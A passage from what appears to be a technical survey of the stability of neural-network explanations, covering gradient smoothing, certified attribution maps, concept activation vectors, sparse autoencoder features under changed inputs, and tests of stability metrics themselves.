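
At β = 10, Ana's and Ben's explanations nearly agree, and Carla's is still right. At β = 1, Ana's and Ben's agree more closely, but the explanation describes a model that puts Ana's risk at 1.19, above the scale's maximum of 1.

Dombrowski and colleagues use the smoothed network to compute the explanation and the original network to make predictions. Accuracy does not suffer, but the explanation belongs to a slightly different network. They found that the gap between the smoothed and original gradient maps shrinks as β grows, but they recommend a β of around 1 for their image networks. They also note that at small β the gradient maps start to resemble those from LRP and guided backpropagation, which is a little worrying because guided backpropagation did poorly on the weight-randomisation test.

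Smoothing by lowering β brought the maps for manipulated images back close to the originals. When the researchers repeated the search against the smoothed explanations, the explanations still moved much less than unsmoothed ones. This second search is essential, since a defence can look good simply because nobody has tested it directly. SmoothGrad did about as well, but it typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while softplus needs one. For a network with one layer, softplus is exactly equivalent to averaging gradients over a certain kind of noise.

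### Results on newer networks

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) measured worst-case changes in gradient maps for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They trained both models from scratch on ten ImageNet classes. Their sensitivity score is the largest distance they could find between two gradient maps scaled to length 1, minus a penalty if the model's output changed.

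| Version | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activations added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Smoother activations during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on steep gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

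If we ignore the penalty, a score of 0.61 means the gradient turned by about 36 degrees, and 0.10 about 6 degrees. The most stable ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes, so ranking these networks by stability alone would select one that no longer works. The result also suggests how different a heavily smoothed network can be from the one it is supposed to explain, although the loss of accuracy depends on β.

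The larger learning rate, which means bigger training steps, gave nearly all of the stability without that drawback. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that big steps keep training out of sharply curved solutions and prove, under idealised assumptions, that this also lowers curvature with respect to the input. Stability therefore depends on the trained model as much as on the explanation method. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a model's owner can also train it so that its explanations mislead a reviewer.

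It is not clear whether transformers are more stable than older networks. In the table, Mehrpanah and colleagues' ordinary ViT is much more stable than their ordinary ResNet-50. But in *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) found larger changes on a pretrained ViT-B/16 than on a pretrained ResNet-18, for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Mehrpanah and colleagues compare only the directions of the maps, while Pesce and colleagues add up absolute differences, which also include changes in overall size. Mehrpanah and colleagues also gave their ordinary ViT ReLU units, although standard ViTs use a smoother activation.

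Attention maps show how much weight a transformer gives to each image patch. The weights add up to 1, and Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the map can move less if the layer is forced to spread them more evenly. The larger learning rate, which made gradients more stable, concentrated the attention and made its maps less stable. A perfectly even map could not move at all, but it would not show which patches received the most attention.

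*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found something close to this with Attention Rollout, which combines attention maps across layers. Attention Rollout's max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was only 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat. The max-sensitivity of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, rose from 0.19 on a convolutional network to 17.2 on ViT-B/16, though a few images dominate the second average. Two maps scaled to length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so some of the increase may come from the size of the maps rather than what they highlight.

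### Guarantees for the map

A search shows that an explanation can move at least a certain distance, but a better search might move it further. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. They compute maps for 100 noisy copies of an image and mark the top K% of pixels in each map as important. A pixel gets a certificate if they can conclude, with high confidence, that it has the same label in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. Its label in this combined map then cannot change under any perturbation with an L2 length below

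R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the noise level, τ is the required share of copies, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10.

This is a small radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 8 brightness levels to every number in a colour photograph has an L2 length of about 12, or 120 times this radius. The certificate also covers only the combined map, so the map from a single run on the original image could still change.

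Across 12 explanation methods and five networks, including ViT-B/16, LRP and RISE gave the best balance of certified pixels and correct location. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. Most gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels when computed at the input. At the final layer of ResNet-18, plain gradients and guided backpropagation had some of the highest shares of certified pixels, but their maps were nearly constant grids. In a test with four photographs side by side, these maps located the right one no better than chance.

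The share of certified pixels can also mislead when K is small, because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. Suppose K is 5% and a method returns new random numbers every time. Each pixel then falls outside the top 5% in about 95% of the copies, well above the required 75%. With enough copies, every pixel would be certified as unimportant, and the method would score 100% even though its output is pure noise. The share of pixels certified as important is more useful, because it would be 0 for this method.

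### Guarantees for the prediction

Some papers use "stability" for a different property. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) treat an explanation as a set of selected features and hide the rest. The explanation is stable if the model's prediction stays the same as more features are revealed. In one of their examples, a transformer sees only the top quarter of a photograph's patches and predicts "goldfish". Revealing one more patch changes the prediction to "axolotl", so the explanation is unstable.

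These scores cannot be compared with the others in this section, which measure whether the explanation changes while the prediction stays the same. Suppose Ana's explanation selects only her debt. Her risk is 0.50 with her missed payments set to 0, and it is still 0.50 when we reveal them, so her explanation is perfectly stable in this sense. Ben's explanation, which selects only his missed payments, is also perfectly stable, even though Ana's and Ben's gradients are as far apart as at the start.

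Checking every possible addition is hopeless. With 64 patches and 16 selected, there are 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion. Xue and colleagues instead change the classifier so that it averages its predictions over many masks, each of which keeps any given patch with probability λ. A newly revealed patch then appears in only a share λ of the masks, so it can move each class probability by at most λ. The prediction is therefore guaranteed for up to

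r = (p_A − p_B) / 2λ

added patches, where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two classes when the model sees only the explanation. If these are 0.8 and 0.1 and λ is 1/8, r is 2.8, so the guarantee covers two patches. Even with complete confidence it could cover only four.

A smaller λ gives a larger radius but hides more of each image, which lowers accuracy, especially for ResNet-50. The guarantee is also cautious, because when Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the prediction, they often found none even when revealing up to half of the image. An explanation that selects every feature is trivially stable because nothing is left to reveal, so the score means little without the size of the explanation.

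Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid the smoothing by estimating how often the prediction survives. Their stability rate is the share of all ways of adding up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it within ε with probability 1 − δ, they need

N ≥ log(2/δ) / 2ε²

random samples. For ε = δ = 0.1 that is 150, whatever the size of the model or the image.

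They also include a null baseline that selects a random quarter of the features. On image classifiers, every method they tested beat it, with LIME and SHAP ahead of the gradient-based methods. On the language model RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart. The rate measures only agreement with the prediction the model makes from the explanation alone, so an explanation that leads the model to the wrong class can still score well.

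Jin and colleagues also offer a stricter certificate. If 22 random additions all preserve the prediction, one can be 90% confident that at most a tenth of all additions would change it. But this certificate also concerns only random changes. Suppose 49 of an image's 196 patches are selected, and revealing one particular unselected patch flips the prediction. If we test random additions of at most one patch, all 22 samples would miss that patch about 86% of the time.

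## Concept directions and sparse autoencoder features under changed inputs

To explain a prediction through concepts, a researcher has to find a concept such as "stripes" inside the network and then measure how much it affects the output. The explanation can become unstable if either result changes.

### Finding a concept and measuring its effect

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a network's internal space that a researcher fits from examples. For "stripes", the researcher runs images with and without stripes through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights are the CAV. A CAV therefore needs labelled examples, unlike CAVE's concepts.

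The concept's effect on an output is

S(x) = g(x) · v

where v is the CAV and g(x) is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations for input x. If S(x) is positive, pushing the activations towards "stripes" would raise the score.

Suppose a layer has two units, the CAV for "stripes" is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient of the zebra score is (0.5, 0.5). The effect of stripes on the score is their dot product, 0.7. If a new set of example images gives the CAV (0.6, −0.8), the effect becomes −0.1, although the zebra photograph hasn't changed. If the CAV stays the same but faint noise in the photograph changes the gradient to (0.3, −0.5), the effect becomes −0.06. In both cases the user sees stripes counting slightly against "zebra", but more example images would help only in the first case, where the CAV changed.

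### How reliably the same direction turns up

*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) tested both steps on six networks. Three were classifiers, with the concepts "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots". The other three, YOLOv5s, Faster R-CNN and SSD, were object detectors, which draw boxes around objects. Their concepts were "head", "torso" and "legs", and the example images were patches from photographs of people pasted onto random noise. Because a detector makes many predictions per image, the researchers computed the gradient separately for each box.

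They fitted each CAV 15 times with different starting conditions and defined

retrieval stability = separability × consistency

Separability is how well the CAV distinguishes its concept from the other two. It is measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of concept images found. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the 15 CAVs. The example images are not perturbed, so consistency measures variation between reruns. This still matters here because a direction that changes between reruns can't produce stable results for changed inputs.

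The size of the CAV made a large difference. A full CAV has a weight for every channel at every position in the layer. Averaging the activations over positions leaves one weight per channel, and averaging over channels leaves one per position. These are the results for the earliest YOLOv5s layer they tested:

| Weights in the CAV | Consistency | Separability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
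| One per position | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| One per channel and position | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

With one weight per channel, every network reached a stability of about 0.9 at its best layer. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend this version as the default.

Stability is the product of consistency and separability, so a CAV that is consistent but useless gets a lower score than its consistency alone would give it. In the last ResNet-50 layer, the CAVs with one weight per position had a consistency of 0.98 but a separability of 0.42. But stability still has a high null baseline. With 20 test images for each of three concepts, a detector that labels every image positive is right a third of the time and gets an F1 score of 0.5. If its vector never changes, its stability is also 0.5, which is higher than the stability in two of the table's three rows.

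Low consistency can also be misleading. In a later YOLOv5s layer, the full CAVs had a separability of 0.94 but a consistency of 0.66, which corresponds to an angle of about 48 degrees between two typical CAVs. With only 80 training images per concept, many directions probably separated the concepts equally well. Two such CAVs can detect a head in the same images but yield different estimates of how much it affects the output.

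Stability rose as the researchers increased the number of images per concept from 20 to 80, but most of the gain usually came by 40 or 60. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that a CAV's variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so doubling the examples roughly halves the variance. The result also held in language models.

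### Whether the effect holds

For the second step, Mikriukov and colleagues compared effects computed from the plain gradient with effects computed from SmoothGrad, using 50 copies of each image with 10% noise. Their concept attribution deviation (CAD) is

CAD = Σ |plain effect − smoothed effect| / Σ |plain effect|

summed over concepts and reruns. If three concepts have plain effects of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4 and smoothed effects of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, the CAD is 0.3/1.0, or 30%, and one of the three signs has flipped.

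They tested ResNet-50 and YOLOv5s. With full CAVs, ResNet's CAD fell from 31% in the earliest layer to 0.7% in the last. In YOLOv5s it was 27–31% in the first six layers and 11–16% in the last four. The sign of the effect agreed in at least 90% of cases at every layer, so the researchers consider the harm from unstable gradients minimal and recommend smoothing mainly for early layers. That seems right for users who only want to know whether a concept counts for or against a prediction, but ranking concepts by the size of their effects calls for more caution.

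The result in ResNet's last layer may be near-perfect simply because the gradient there is nearly the same for every photograph. Little more than an averaging step and a linear layer follows that layer. The signs of the effects fit this explanation. Across 500 images and three concepts, exactly 500 effects were positive and 1,000 were negative, as we would expect if one concept always had a positive effect and the other two always had a negative one.

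People often summarise the effects for a whole class with TCAV (Testing with CAVs), the share of the class's images with a positive S(x). *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that this share can stay unstable even when the CAV is very precise. If a concept has almost no effect on 100 zebra photographs, a tiny change in the CAV could move every S(x) from 0.01 to −0.01, and the TCAV score would drop from 1 to 0. More examples make the CAV more precise, but for a neutral concept the sign of S(x) can still be positive or negative by chance.

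Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where S is the concept's effect, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. With α = 10, an effect of 0.01 counts as 0.54, −0.01 as 0.46 and 0.5 as almost exactly 1. A very small α would give every concept a score near 0.5, so they derive α from statistical assumptions. One of their choices makes the score equal to the probability that the concept's effect is positive.

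### Concepts in photographs of the retina

Researchers can also test concepts without access to a network's internals, by hiding parts of the input. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) did this with 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public datasets. Two models rated three concepts in each photograph: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The models were MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered a fixed prompt.

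The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 copies with different combinations of regions blacked out. They then fitted a simpler surrogate model, as in LIME, but used it to find which regions mattered for each concept's score instead of for a prediction. The fit gave more weight to copies that resembled the original.

Fidelity here is R², the share of the variation in concept scores that the surrogate reproduces. It averaged 0.85 for MedSAM and 0.51 for the vision-language model. Because the surrogate misses about half the variation for the vision-language model, its list of important regions for that model is doubtful even if it is stable.

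To measure stability, they added a date or a hospital logo to the photograph and compared the important regions before and after. The score is the Jaccard index, the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The ranges are across the four datasets:

| Concept | Model | Date added | Logo added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | MedSAM | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 |
| Blood vessels | MedSAM | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 |
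| Lesions | MedSAM | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 |
| Optic disc | Vision-language | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |
| Blood vessels | Vision-language | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Lesions | Vision-language | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |

Mollapour and colleagues conclude that no model is uniformly more stable, and the table supports this. However, the lower scores may be no better than chance. Twenty of the 48 published scores are 0.43, 0.66 or 0.67. Two lists of five regions have a Jaccard index of 3/7 = 0.43 if they share three regions and 4/6 = 0.67 if they share four, so the comparison probably used the top five regions. If there are only seven regions to choose from, two random lists of five have an average index of 0.57.

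The vision-language model's lesion explanations were among the most stable, but they did poorly on the paper's faithfulness test. The correlation between how much lesion evidence the researchers hid and how much the lesion score changed was only 0.18 to 0.45. If the score changes little when lesions are hidden, it may also change little when a logo appears, which could account for the stability.

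### Sparse autoencoder features

A CAV requires someone to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of features from a model's activations. A language model represents each token, which is a word or part of a word, as a list of activations h at every layer. The SAE converts that list into feature values z and then tries to rebuild it:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

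ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W and b terms are learned weights and biases, and ĥ is the rebuilt list. The function φ sets most features to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. A dictionary might have 65,000 features, with 50 to 70 active on a given token. People or other language models then label each feature by reading texts that activate it.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (first released as *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*), Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much sparse autoencoder (SAE) features change when a single token changes. They used short texts and the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and compared pairs of texts by the top-k overlap of their SAE features.

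When they searched for the most disruptive token, feature overlap with the original text fell to roughly 20–30%. The unrelated texts they used for comparison were pairs selected for overlap below 30%, or 35% for the smallest model. One token could therefore change a text's features about as much as swapping in an unrelated text. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual active features they targeted.

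The language models themselves seemed much less affected. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to detect one broad property per dataset, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. After the token change, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The models' summaries of the texts sometimes differed but rarely reflected the changed token.

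This is good evidence that the broad topic stayed the same, but weaker evidence that the model's computation did. The SAE computes its features from the activations, so the activations must have changed too. A classifier for "harmful" would miss many finer changes.

Ordinary synonyms changed the active features much less. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, average overlap was between 66% and 73%, and none of the individually tested features switched on or off. The features tested for switching off were the five most active ones, so the features that were lost must have been weaker.

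### Features close to the cutoff

Later work helps explain why weaker features disappear. Suppose an SAE keeps only the three highest-scoring features, and the top four scores are 5.0, 3.1, 2.02 and 2.00. Rewording the input can move the last two scores by 0.02 each and swap their order, so the SAE drops the third feature and keeps the fourth, although the activations have hardly changed.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found this effect in SAEs trained on GPT-2. They measured sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time and those farthest away 0.6% of the time. In one case, a feature that had barely made the top 128 fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

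When the researchers enlarged the SAE from 3,072 features with k = 32 to 12,288 with k = 128, sensitivity fell more for rare features (from 0.65 to 0.59) than for common ones (from 0.998 to 0.956). When they varied the two settings separately, raising k lowered rare-feature sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while changing the dictionary size made a difference of only 1.9 points. Raising k also improved reconstruction of the activations, so choosing k by reconstruction alone would make rare features less stable.

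They then added a training penalty for features that fall below their competitors on a paraphrase. On GPT-2, rare-feature sensitivity on new texts rose from 0.47 to 0.56 with almost no loss in reconstruction, but the same method did not help on Gemma 2 9B. The share of active GPT-2 features that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 0.69 to 0.76, but it also rose on a mismatched paraphrase, from about 0.45 to 0.51. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from features staying active more often whatever the text means.

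Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features on new texts instead of paraphrases. They showed a language model examples that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar texts. Of 1,347 features that scored as highly interpretable, 82 activated on at most half of their new texts. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples. The rate for real examples themselves was only slightly higher, at 83%, so badly written texts do not explain the failures. A feature labelled "harmful requests" may therefore miss many harmful requests, even if every text that activates it fits the label.

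### Which changes of wording should not matter?

Researchers can limit noise in an image to a few brightness levels, but text has no comparable scale. Inserting "not" into "the loan is safe" adds one word and reverses the meaning, while "the borrower will almost certainly repay" shares only one word with the original and means nearly the same. Li and colleagues assume that the number of changed tokens roughly reflects how much the meaning changes. That may hold for typical edits, but a search for the most disruptive token could select edits for which it doesn't.

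Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared six kinds of change across 1,000 prompts, eight language models and 27 SAEs. The table gives the Jaccard index of the active features before and after:

| Change to the prompt | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Adding a competing task and an instruction to ignore it | 0.36 |
| Adding an unrelated sentence | 0.38 |
| Putting the prompt in a labelled format | 0.38 |
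| Asking the model to restate and answer it | 0.39 |
| Adding punctuation | 0.69 |
| Replacing a word | 0.78 |

Li and colleagues' measure would give higher figures than these for the same overlap. If two texts each activate 100 features and share 55, that measure is 0.55 and the Jaccard index is 0.38.

In the example for the last row, the person who bought concert tickets changes from Maya to Olivia. Replacing a word disturbed the features least, even though it changes a fact in this example. Adding a label such as "Prompt:" disturbed them far more without changing any facts. Feature overlap is therefore a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

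The large effect of added text isn't necessarily a fault in the features. When Mei and Ma stopped Pythia, one of the eight models, from attending to the added text, the features' response fell to 5.5% of its original size for unrelated sentences and 9.6% for competing tasks. The features had changed mainly because the model was processing the extra words, and a faithful explanation should reflect that.

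Text also lacks a pixel grid or mesh to show which positions to compare, and each study handles this differently:

- Mei and Ma keep one phrase unchanged in every version and read the features at its last token. This works for added text but not for a complete rewording.
- Huang, Jiang and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens in each text. This removes the need to match positions, but it also hides where a feature was active.
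- Li and colleagues add the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and compare the features at the end. Those words are the same every time, which could raise the overlap between any two texts.

Some features should change when the wording does. A feature for the word "physician" should switch off when someone writes "doctor" instead. Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare features may specifically encode wording or grammar, so low sensitivity doesn't always mean a feature is bad. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a related pattern across SAEs trained with different random seeds. Features that didn't reappear were more likely to track capital letters, punctuation or word fragments, while those that did were more likely to represent how words function in context.

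A more informative test would pair each paraphrase with a small edit that changes the meaning. A feature for negation should stay active when "the loan is not safe" becomes "the loan isn't safe", and switch off when someone deletes "not". A feature that is always active would pass the paraphrase test but fail the deletion test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for images by matching SAE features to human-labelled concepts and then changing specific attributes. It found that larger dictionaries can make features follow those changes less well. In text, someone still has to decide for each feature whether an edit changed what the feature is supposed to track.

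## How to test a stability metric itself

Researchers test a stability metric by building cases where they know roughly what the answer should be. They can't compare its scores with the true ones, because nobody has the correct explanation for each decision of a large neural network. To build a test case, they might destroy what a network has learned, replace an explanation with random numbers, or use an explanation that has no connection to the model. If a metric gives the wrong result in one of these easy cases, there is little reason to trust it in harder ones.

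### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised the weight-randomisation test that guided backpropagation failed. They randomised the weights one layer after another, starting at the output, and compared the attribution maps after each step with the originals.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized, as they should if they reflect what a network has learned. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized, and so did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM.

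The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how one compares the maps. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the maps stayed visibly similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients roughly multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. For a row of pixels (0, 0.9, 0.8, 0), gradients of (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, −0.2) give the map (0, 0.27, 0.32, 0), and the unrelated gradients (−0.6, −0.4, 0.5, 0.1) give (0, −0.36, 0.40, 0). Both maps highlight the two bright pixels, so a heat map without signs can look sensible even when the network has been randomized.

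In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images. The guided backpropagation maps changed this time, but they still put positive attribution on most of a handwritten digit, so a person could easily mistake them for real explanations.

Many attribution maps also look much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a one-layer network. The gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern stays the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even if the weights are random.

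An edge detector can do very well on a stability test because its map does not depend on the model. For a row of pixels (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8), the absolute differences between neighbours are (0, 0.6, 0). Faint noise might change the pixels to (0.21, 0.19, 0.81, 0.80) and the differences to (0.02, 0.62, 0.01). If we scale both difference maps to length 1, they are only 0.04 apart on a scale from 0 to 2.

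Critics of weight randomisation have identified other factors that can affect the result. Adebayo and colleagues themselves note that an untrained network's architecture already shapes how it processes images, so a map that changes little after randomisation may still contain information about the architecture. The test remains in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new vision transformer. It found low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, although Pearson correlation gave higher values than rank correlation.

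### Minor and disruptive changes

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests the metrics instead of the explanation methods. Its framework, MetaQuantus, makes minor changes that leave the model's prediction the same and disruptive changes that alter it. A metric's scores should barely move after a minor change and move clearly after a disruptive one. For images, a minor change might add noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel, and a disruptive one noise of up to 1. A second version multiplies the model's weights by random numbers that stay close to 1 for a minor change and vary widely for a disruptive one.

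MetaQuantus averages four numbers, each from 0 to 1. The table shows the ImageNet results for two stability metrics, averaged over both versions of the test. It also shows two dummy metrics that Hedström and colleagues built to fail. One always returns the same scores, and the other returns random scores.

| What should happen | Max-sensitivity | Local Lipschitz | Same scores | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
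| Scores stay similar after a minor change | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Explanation methods keep their ranks after a minor change | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Scores differ after a disruptive change | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Scores get worse after a disruptive change | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Across four image datasets, the stability metrics and the randomisation tests scored highest of five groups of metrics. But they scored only 0.61, and a metric that always returns the same scores gets 0.50. Faithfulness Correlation averaged 0.48, below that baseline.

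The scale is also slightly unfair to metrics that use random sampling. The first row is an average p-value from a statistical test of whether the scores changed. When only the random sample changes, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. The 0.48 and 0.53 are therefore about as good as a sampling metric can get, and the best possible overall score for such a metric is about 0.88.

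The low numbers in the fourth row look more serious. In one version of the test, a disruptive change made the max-sensitivity score worse in only 2% of comparisons. However, it isn't clear that stability should fall when a model breaks. For example, a linear model has the same gradient for every input, whatever its weights are, so scrambling the weights leaves the correct max-sensitivity at 0. MetaQuantus would count that correct result as a failure. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid, since it may give consistent scores without measuring what it should.

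A simpler check is to compute a metric several times on the same images. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) did this 100 times on each of 256 images for two faithfulness metrics, and compared the variation between repeats with the variation between images. One metric was much noisier than the other, especially on datasets with large images. The same check would work for max-sensitivity, which researchers often estimate from only 10 to 50 noisy copies of an image.

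### Cases with a known answer

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, which replaces the maximum with a mean. They trained a decision tree on synthetic images of squares, crosses and circles. The exact explanation for each image is the pixels the tree checked to reach its answer, weighted by how useful each check was. They expected these explanations to be perfectly stable, which means a score of 0, and both metrics gave that score.

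They then used random numbers for both the explanations and the predictions. They concluded that the metrics are unreliable because the metrics failed to identify these explanations as unstable.

Both cases are somewhat ambiguous. A correct explanation of a tree should change when noise sends an image down a different branch, and this tree, with 64,337 nodes, had many places where that could happen. A score of exactly 0 may therefore mean only that the noise was too weak to change any path. The random case is hard to score because the distance has no upper limit, so no particular value means "random".

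Scaling every explanation to length 1 helps because two unrelated random maps of a large image are then almost exactly at right angles and 1.41 apart. On this scale, the most faithful ImageNet explanation in experiments by Yeh and colleagues scored 1.33, almost as unstable as random maps. Both metrics remain in use, for example in *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that read documents.

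Paul and colleagues tested 3D consistency metrics for generated images on the principle that sets of photographs of one real scene should always score better than sets corrupted with other scenes or noise.

MEt3R, a metric that reconstructs 3D geometry from pairs of pictures and compares the matching points, ranked the corrupted sets correctly in only 23% of comparisons. It scored random mixtures of scenes better than real scenes at every set size, and it also scored pure noise better than real scenes. The errors start in the reconstruction step. In the random mixtures, about 89% of pairs show different scenes and should have no overlap, but DUSt3R, one of the reconstruction models MEt3R can use, found no overlap in only 26% of pairs.

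A metric can pass one known-answer test and fail another. Replacing MEt3R's plain average with a summary of the whole distribution of errors raised the success rate to 71%, but the new version still failed every comparison with pure noise. Another metric, PRISM-MMD, detected pure noise every time but detected random mixtures in only 29% of comparisons.

Paul and colleagues had more success with COLMAP, older reconstruction software that rejects pictures whose geometry doesn't fit together. Its scores for mixtures and noise were at or near zero. They also compared the metrics with human judgments of eight image-generation methods. With nine input views, their main COLMAP metric had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking on one dataset, and MEt3R's was 0.24.

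### Stability across retrained models

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, change the model instead of the input. They divide the training photographs into groups and, for each group, train a network on all the others. They then explain the same photograph with a network that trained on it and one that did not. Because the photograph is the same, they can compare the two explanation maps pixel by pixel.

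Their first measure, MeGe, uses photographs that both networks classify correctly:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance between the two explanations)

If the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, MeGe is 1/1.2 = 0.83. The second measure, ReCo, also uses photographs that only one of the networks gets right, where the explanations ought to differ. It measures how well a single threshold separates the distances for these photographs from the distances used in MeGe. If the new distances are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.35 separates the two groups perfectly.

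An edge detector gives the same map for both networks, so every distance is 0. Its MeGe is a perfect 1, but its ReCo is the lowest possible because no threshold can separate identical distances. Reporting both measures therefore reveals a problem that MeGe alone would not show.

Fel and colleagues tested several networks, explanation methods and image datasets, including ImageNet. They found that 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than their input does, scored higher on both measures than ordinary networks with similar accuracy. They also found that popular faithfulness measures alone were not enough to identify trustworthy explanations.

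A low MeGe can result from differences between the networks rather than a flaw in the explanation method. If one network recognises zebras by their stripes and another by the grass behind them, faithful explanations of the two should differ.

### Perturbations and reruns

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* applies the same formula as MeGe to a wider range of changes. Its Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) is

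ERI = 1 / (1 + D)

where D is the average change in the explanation. Different versions of the index cover input noise, duplicated features, updates to the model, shifts in the data and consecutive moments in a time series.

The paper tests explanation methods on brain recordings, movement data, electricity demand in Norway and small photographs. Gradient methods and SHAP were often unstable. Mutual information and HSIC, which measure how strongly each feature is related to the model's output, did consistently better. The paper includes these two only as reference baselines, because they describe a whole dataset rather than individual predictions. A score for a whole dataset can hardly change when one input does, so they did better partly because the index gives high scores to explanations that ignore the individual case.

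The version for duplicated features has a different problem, because it can count a sensible change in attribution as instability. Suppose a model uses temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a method gives each column an attribution of 0.3. If we remove Fahrenheit, the method sensibly gives Celsius 0.6. The paper's definition drops the Fahrenheit attribution instead of adding it to the Celsius one, so it compares 0.3 with 0.6 and treats the difference as instability.

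Attribution separability, the measure that Conti and colleagues propose, leaves the input and the model unchanged and looks only at rerun variation. They run a method many times on one input, so each feature gets a distribution of attributions. They then measure how little the distributions of two features overlap, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ,

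separability = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), where z = gap between the centres / 2σ

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.05, a gap of 0.20 gives 0.98 and a gap of 0.05 gives 0.55, so the order of the second pair is much less reliable. Their k-stability is the number of features, counted from the top of the ranking, for which separability stays above a chosen threshold.

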